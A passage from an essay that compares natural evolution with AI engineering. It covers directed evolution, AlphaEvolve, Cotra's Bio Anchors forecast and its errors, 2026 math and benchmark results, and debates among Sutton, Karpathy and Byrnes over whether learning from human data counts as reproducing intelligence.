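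Thompson could find such a circuit because he tested it on the chip itself instead of in a simulation. A physical test needs no computing and includes every relevant law of physics, whether or not anyone understands it. Natural selection has always had this advantage. An engineer who simulates a design needs computing power to do so and may leave out the effect that matters.

In directed evolution, chemists mutate an enzyme's gene at random, test the results and repeat with the best ones. In 1993 Frances Arnold reported using this method on an enzyme that normally works in water. After three rounds, she had a version that was 256 times as active as the original in a strong organic solvent. It had ten mutations whose combined effect nobody could have predicted. Arnold chose the goal and the starting enzyme, and random mutation produced the changes she didn't know how to design. AI programs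 can now design some new proteins directly, but chemists still often use directed evolution to improve them.

Real-world tests can also correct a badly chosen goal. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that produce several variants of themselves and keep the one an evaluator scores highest. More variants always speed up adaptation. In the best case the gain grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from 10 to 1,000 variants triples it. If the evaluator has the wrong target, more variants only bring the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the population because it acts on actual reproduction, but this may take a long time.

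### Do blind and directed search look the same?

In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, Spiro (2026) claims that blind and directed search leave the same statistical pattern. Spiro collected 935 experiments in which AI researchers removed or altered part of a neural network and measured the effect. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68% made the network worse, 19% made little difference and 13% made it better. In the organisms Spiro compares with these networks, 1 to 6% of mutations are beneficial. The distributions have similar shapes, with many small effects and a few very harmful ones. Spiro concludes that the landscape determines the pattern, and that the higher share of beneficial changes in the networks measures the advantage of directed search.

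Taken at face value, that advantage is only a factor of about 2 to 13. But the experiments don't measure how often engineers' new ideas succeed. If removing a component improves a network, that shows the component was doing harm. The 13% also depends on how Spiro gathered the data. None of the 140 experiments collected by hand showed an improvement, compared with 15% of the 795 that a language model extracted from papers.

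The biological data are also weak, because Spiro had to reconstruct the distribution for most species from published summaries. Spiro acknowledges that ordinary software shows a similar pattern when programmers deliberately damage it, so the pattern may be typical of anything built from many working parts. Even a perfect match would not show how fast either search runs, because two searches can face the same mixture of good and bad changes while one tests a change in a second and the other takes a generation.

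### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Some of the most productive recent systems combine design with selection. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of computer programs. A language model takes some of the best as input and generates changes, other software runs and scores the new versions, and the good ones join the collection. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, recovering about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

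The scoring and selection resemble natural selection, but the variation is very different from random mutation. The language model can change several lines together, make changes that prepare for a later step, and apply a technique from an unrelated field in its training data. Gradient descent on human-written text and code produced these abilities. Selection adds a check on the model's proposals, since the model often can't predict which of them will work.

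A run can be very small because the proposals are much better than random ones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) covers 121 runs of such systems. A typical run of 100 rounds produced about 100 programs and called the language model about 134 times. By contrast, each of Lenski's populations of *E. coli* produces hundreds of thousands of new mutants a day.

It is less certain how much the evolutionary part contributes. An alternative is to ask the same language model for many independent solutions and keep the best. Researchers often compare the two methods by the number of programs proposed, but *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that an evolutionary proposal uses 4.6 to 7.2 times as much text as an independent one, because the model has to read earlier programs first. When both methods use the same amount of text, evolution wins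 less often than when they propose the same number of programs. In those tests, though, evolution was still improving when independent sampling had stopped, so longer runs would probably favour evolution more.

Later systems apply the method on a larger scale or to themselves. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that help. They also see a resemblance to evolution in the work that OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In 88 hours, about 10,000 AI agents proved that a smoothly driven flow can break down in a finite time, and they spent another 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check. The agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the promising results. Separate animal species can hardly share partial results at all.

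### When to expect to beat an evolved design

In 2009 Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, writing about drugs and other ways of enhancing human abilities, proposed a way to judge whether a change to an evolved system is likely to be an improvement. They advised asking why, if the change is so good, we have not already evolved to have it. They accepted three kinds of answer.

**Conditions have changed.** A trade-off that suited our ancestors may not suit us. A brain that used more energy could have been fatal when food was scarce, but many people today could easily eat enough to fuel one. A computer in a data centre can use thousands of times as much power as a brain.

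**An engineer can choose a different goal.** Evolution favours reproduction, but people often have other aims. Contraception lowers biological fitness, for example, but it works very well for the people who use it. Similarly, an engineer who wants a machine to prove theorems doesn't have to care whether that ability would help an animal raise young.

**Evolution may have been unable to reach the better design.** The design may lie beyond a fitness valley, need variation that never arose, or offer an advantage too small for selection to act on. It may also need parts that no organism can make, such as copper wires or silicon chips.

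If none of these answers applies, Bostrom and Sandberg would expect the change to have a hidden drawback. Suppose a company sells a pill that improves memory by slightly raising the level of a chemical the brain already makes. Mutations that raise the level must have arisen many times, and a better memory would probably have helped our ancestors. Unless the company can explain why selection did not favour those mutations, the pill probably does harm the company has not found.

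## How quickly has engineering reproduced intelligence so far?

Turing proposed his child machine in 1950, and 76 years later AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Evolution took at least 550 million years to get from the first nervous systems to humans. Engineers have taken far less time, but a fair comparison also has to account for how much computing each search used and what it started from.

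### Fourteen orders of magnitude

The largest training run with a known or estimated size produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Newer models have not necessarily used more. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the state of the art.

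| | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor (10⁴¹) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10²³ | 18 |
| One human brain, from birth to age 32 | about 10²⁴ | 17 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | less than 10²⁶ | more than 15 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 14 |

By Cotra's figures, the animal brains on Earth together perform as much computation every 50 seconds as xAI used to train Grok 4.

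The training figures are rough. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) warns that outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30, and that almost no leading model of the past year has one. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more. But even a run 30 times the size of Grok 4's would be almost 13 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

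A bigger problem is that the anchor counts evolution's whole search, including every animal that left no descendants, while a training run leaves out the experiments that came before it, which can use substantial computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for its development as a whole. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a single Microsoft site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Even if we allow generously for experiments by assuming a thousand sites of that size, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run they would need nearly 2 billion years to reach 10⁴¹ FLOP.

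So nobody has come close to repeating evolution by Cotra's measure. Whatever engineers have achieved, they achieved some other way.

### How the forecast fared

Cotra's 2020 forecast for transformative AI centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander thinks this was about twenty years too late and traces most of the error to one input.

The forecast depended on effective computing, which is the amount of computing available multiplied by how efficiently researchers use it. Cotra expected effective computing to grow about 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, the expected rate would have multiplied effective computing by about 600, while the actual rate multiplied it by about 140,000.

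Computing actually grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold. Alexander says the forecasters expected a total of 3.6-fold (the match with the computing figure is a coincidence, or possibly a slip). They expected efficiency to improve by only about 30% a year, which leaves 2.8-fold for computing. On these numbers, about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Some of the rest came from leaving out the length of training runs. Epoch AI finds that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018.

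Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that a 2019 program could match one from 2012 with 44 times less computing, an improvement of about 70% a year. She lowered this rate because she expected slower progress on a broader task, and warned that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model. But later research found that efficiency improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. When the analyst John Crox put the observed growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, its median date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

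Critics replied that Alexander was being too kind. They thought the hard part was estimating how much computing human-level AI needs, and that Cotra's anchors had no real connection to the answer. For example, it is hard to see what the nervous systems of individual nematodes have to do with how humans evolved. Averaging several anchors cancels out small errors, but it can't correct an estimate if the method behind the anchors is wrong. Alexander had noted that the highest and lowest anchors cancelled out, leaving roughly the estimate that the human brain alone would give, but he conceded that this might have been luck.

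Alexander and the critics also disagree about whether Yudkowsky was right to expect a new kind of method. From 2024, models became much better at difficult problems because developers let them reason at length before answering. The critics count this as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted, while Alexander considers it too small to qualify.

The critics are right that none of this confirms the evolution anchor. The anchor had little weight in the forecast, and as an upper bound it would still hold even if human-level AI needed a trillion times less computing. The forecast also hasn't had its real test, since no AI system has yet had an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But the growth rates are evidence of how well engineers search. In five years, they found methods that made training more than 200 times as efficient.

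Better methods may now matter even more. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had become the main source of growth in abilities. As 机器之心 reports, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, although it would still need a lot of computing for experiments. Ritchie explains that progress that depends mainly on know-how has fewer limits on its speed, because chip factories, data centres and power lines take years to build.

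### What the systems can do

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

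Progress on ordinary work has also been fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which still fell short on more than half the projects. In a trial that same month, described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

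The same models also make mistakes that look absurd given their ability in mathematics. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They started from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong and at least three out of four people had got right. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

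To test consistency, Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and required a model to answer each variant correctly four times. The top five models passed an average of 85.8% of the sets. This is a harsh standard, because a model with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would pass only about 85%. People didn't take this version of the test. On a single try at the original question in each set, they scored 90.8%, lower than the best models. So the models aren't unusually careless, but many of their mistakes are ones people would rarely make.

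### Is perception the harder part?

About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most often a misjudged position or a miscount. People, by contrast, were least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%) across all the questions that Kelly and colleagues considered. The models averaged 98% on mathematics and 83% on vision. The human and model figures come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

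Longer reasoning barely improved the models' performance on visual tasks. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, the share of sets it passed fell from 97.5% to 55.1% in mathematics, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer easily, also found consistent weaknesses.

Moravec and Brooks would have predicted this order, since both thought sensing and moving were harder to build than reasoning. But the gap in vision is closing quickly. Claude Fable 5.1, from August 2026, passed 30.5% of the visual sets, and its successor, Fable 5.2, passed 62.4% later the same year.

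Robots had further to go than language models, which by autumn 2025 had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed robot on wheels tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it did not always succeed. In November the company reported that a robot had made espresso drinks for most of a day, after improving through practice and human corrections. The company 1X began taking orders for a household robot that autumn, and planned to have remote human operators guide it through chores it could not yet do alone.

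Brooks argued in September 2025 that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because videos leave out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and engineers had no comparable way to record what those sensors detect.

His argument suggests another explanation for the order in which abilities arrived. Moravec thought that old abilities are hard to match because selection has refined them for so long, but handling objects may also be hard to match because little training data exists for it. The internet holds trillions of words but almost no record of what fingers feel as they tie a shoelace.

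Vision can help separate the two explanations, because it evolved long ago and the internet is full of pictures. By 2015, programs could name the main object in a photograph about as accurately as a person on a standard test, years before any program could write a coherent essay. That favours the data explanation. But models that can prove new theorems can still miscount the objects in a picture, which favours Moravec's explanation. Both are probably partly right.

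Brooks also thought that reasoning would be simple once a machine could sense and act, so engineers should build those abilities first. This claim has fared worse, because language models learned to reason without bodies. Perhaps they could do so only because they learned from the writing of people who had bodies.

### Copying the answer

Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, after pretraining, models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants through reinforcement learning.

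People wrote most of the text used in pretraining. Someone who works through a problem on paper leaves a record of the steps, and a network that learns to predict such records has to reproduce some of the reasoning behind them. Evolution produced the brains that did this reasoning, and thousands of years of culture supplied the concepts. On this view, engineers started from the results of evolution's search instead of repeating it, and the gap of 14 orders of magnitude between Grok 4 and the evolution anchor partly reflects the search they skipped.

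Training on images also depends on people. They chose what to photograph and which pictures to keep, and they wrote the captions that models use to learn what the pictures show.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, made a related argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent creature needs to predict what will happen. A squirrel tries something, observes the result and adjusts, without anyone showing it the right answer. Sutton also thinks a creature needs a goal of its own, because otherwise nothing makes one action better than another. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding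 human intelligence.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in October 2025 that Sutton's account of animals leaves out what they inherit. A newborn zebra runs within hours, and it can't have learned that by trial and error. Evolution supplied most of the ability before the zebra was born. Engineers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy regards pretraining as an easier but rather poor substitute for it. He accepts that the result is a different kind of mind, and says engineers are building "ghosts" rather than animals.

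Reinforcement learning complicates the charge of copying, because the model tries out solutions and learns from whether they work. We can get an idea of its contribution from figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. 机器之心 gives the losses alongside scores on Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many tests:

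| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI had used far more reinforcement learning on o1 and o3. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored lower than o1. A good deal of o3's ability therefore came from reinforcement learning. But that training started from a network that had already learned from human writing, and most of the problems it practised on probably came from people too.

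Some programs have needed no human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. After three days it beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to none. The earlier version had first learned by imitating human players, so in this case human data was only a shortcut. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and nobody has trained a system this way to hold a conversation or run a business.

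The mathematical results of 2026 also rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the model only copies what people have written. No human text contained a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, so the model could not have copied it. The model did get the language of mathematics, many techniques and a question worth asking from people, but human mathematicians also learn these from others.

### Inborn rewards

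Karpathy's zebra example raises the question of what evolution gives a newborn animal. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued in another interview with Patel in 2025 that AI researchers have paid too much attention to the brain's learning rule and wiring, and too little to the objectives that guide its learning. Pretraining has a single simple objective, but Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many specialised ones, which become active at different stages of life.

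He drew on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex and takes up about 96% of the brain's volume, starts out with almost no knowledge and learns during life. The smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has inborn circuits that determine what counts as good or bad, and it steers the larger part's learning.

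The genome can help a child learn to fear spiders by specifying a crude detector in the brainstem that responds to small, scuttling shapes and triggers alarm. It can't contain the concept of a spider, because the cortex forms its concepts after birth and stores them differently in every brain. But the cortex learns to predict when the alarm will come, and soon the word "spider" or the thought of one makes the child uneasy, even though neither activates the detector. Byrnes thinks social feelings, such as the wish for other people's approval, work similarly, though nobody has identified the circuits.

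If this is right, it helps explain how a small genome can produce a capable brain. The genome needs to specify only a general learning system and a set of rewards, and experience supplies the rest. It also means the rewards could be the part that took evolution longest to find. They would take up little of the genome, but selection could test a new reward only through the lives of animals that had it.

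Marblestone cites surveys that found a much greater variety of cell types in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cortex. We would expect this if evolution had to build a separate circuit for each reward but could use the same basic circuit throughout the cortex. The evidence is indirect, because the brainstem and hypothalamus also control breathing, temperature and hunger, and many of their cell types may exist for those jobs.

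Engineers have so far used much cruder rewards. When they train a model on mathematics, they reward it for correct answers, and this has been enough to produce new theorems. It may not be enough for abilities that are harder to grade. A child can play with blocks for an hour without being scored because something in the brain makes the game worth continuing.

### Learning from fewer examples

People learn from far fewer words than language models do. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), or roughly 11 trillion words. That is more than 100,000 times as many.

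The AI researcher Yann LeCun objects that children also learn from what they see. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte per second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than all of Llama 3.1's training text. By this estimate, children learn from a large amount of raw data. But the visual data can't explain how they learn language from so few words, because children born blind take in far less data and still learn to talk at close to the usual age.

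Supporters of the comparison with evolution reasonably say that we should count our ancestors' experience as well, because a child's brain comes prepared. But that experience can reach the child only through the genome, which holds 750 megabytes. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much. Evolution must therefore have given us mostly a good way of learning, rather than anything like the store of facts that a model acquires in pretraining.

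Karpathy makes a similar distinction within pretraining. A network picks up facts, and it also develops internal circuits that let it learn from the text a user gives it. He thinks the circuits are the valuable part, and that memorising so many facts may even get in the way.

The fairest comparison may therefore be between a person and a model that has finished its training. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Like people, it learned from very few examples. But it retained nothing after the session ended, so it could not build on the lesson the next day as a person could.

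Driving shows the gap more clearly. A teenager can usually learn to drive with tens of hours of practice. Waymo's cars had driven millions of miles on public roads before the company let them carry passengers without a safety driver. Some of the difference comes from the teenager's 16 years of seeing and moving, and some from the company's higher standard of safety, but nobody knows how much of it these two factors explain.

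### What would count as reproducing intelligence?

Engineers can reply that using evolution's product is a good method. Otto Lilienthal measured the curved wings of storks before he built his gliders in the 1890s, and he is still credited with flying. Evolution also reuses what already works, as when a working gene is duplicated or one cell takes in another and keeps it. Humans depend on what others have already developed too, since a child who grew up with no contact with other people would not learn to speak or prove theorems.

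The history of insulin shows what this reply leaves out. For about 60 years after 1922, drug companies extracted insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. It kept patients alive, and its source did not matter to them. But the companies could not have produced it without the animals, and their success was not evidence of how hard it would be to make insulin from scratch.

People who care mainly about results would accept a machine that does what people do, however it learned. Karpathy, for example, defines human-level AI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. In October 2025 he thought this was about a decade away. The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable measure of progress by that standard, though it leaves out physical work and any job that takes months to learn.

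Sutton would want a system that pursues goals in the world and keeps learning from what happens to it. He would be more impressed by one that learned as well as a squirrel than by one that passed every written exam. Byrnes instead asks whether AI systems could invent language, mathematics and industry without being given training data, as humans did over thousands of years. He doubts that language models could. Nobody has tested this by leaving a population of AI systems to develop a culture with no human text to start from.

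A more practical experiment would limit the human knowledge instead of removing it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people had written by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would show that a model can make a leap in physics as great as Einstein's, but it would not satisfy Sutton or Byrnes, because the model would still have learned from human writing.
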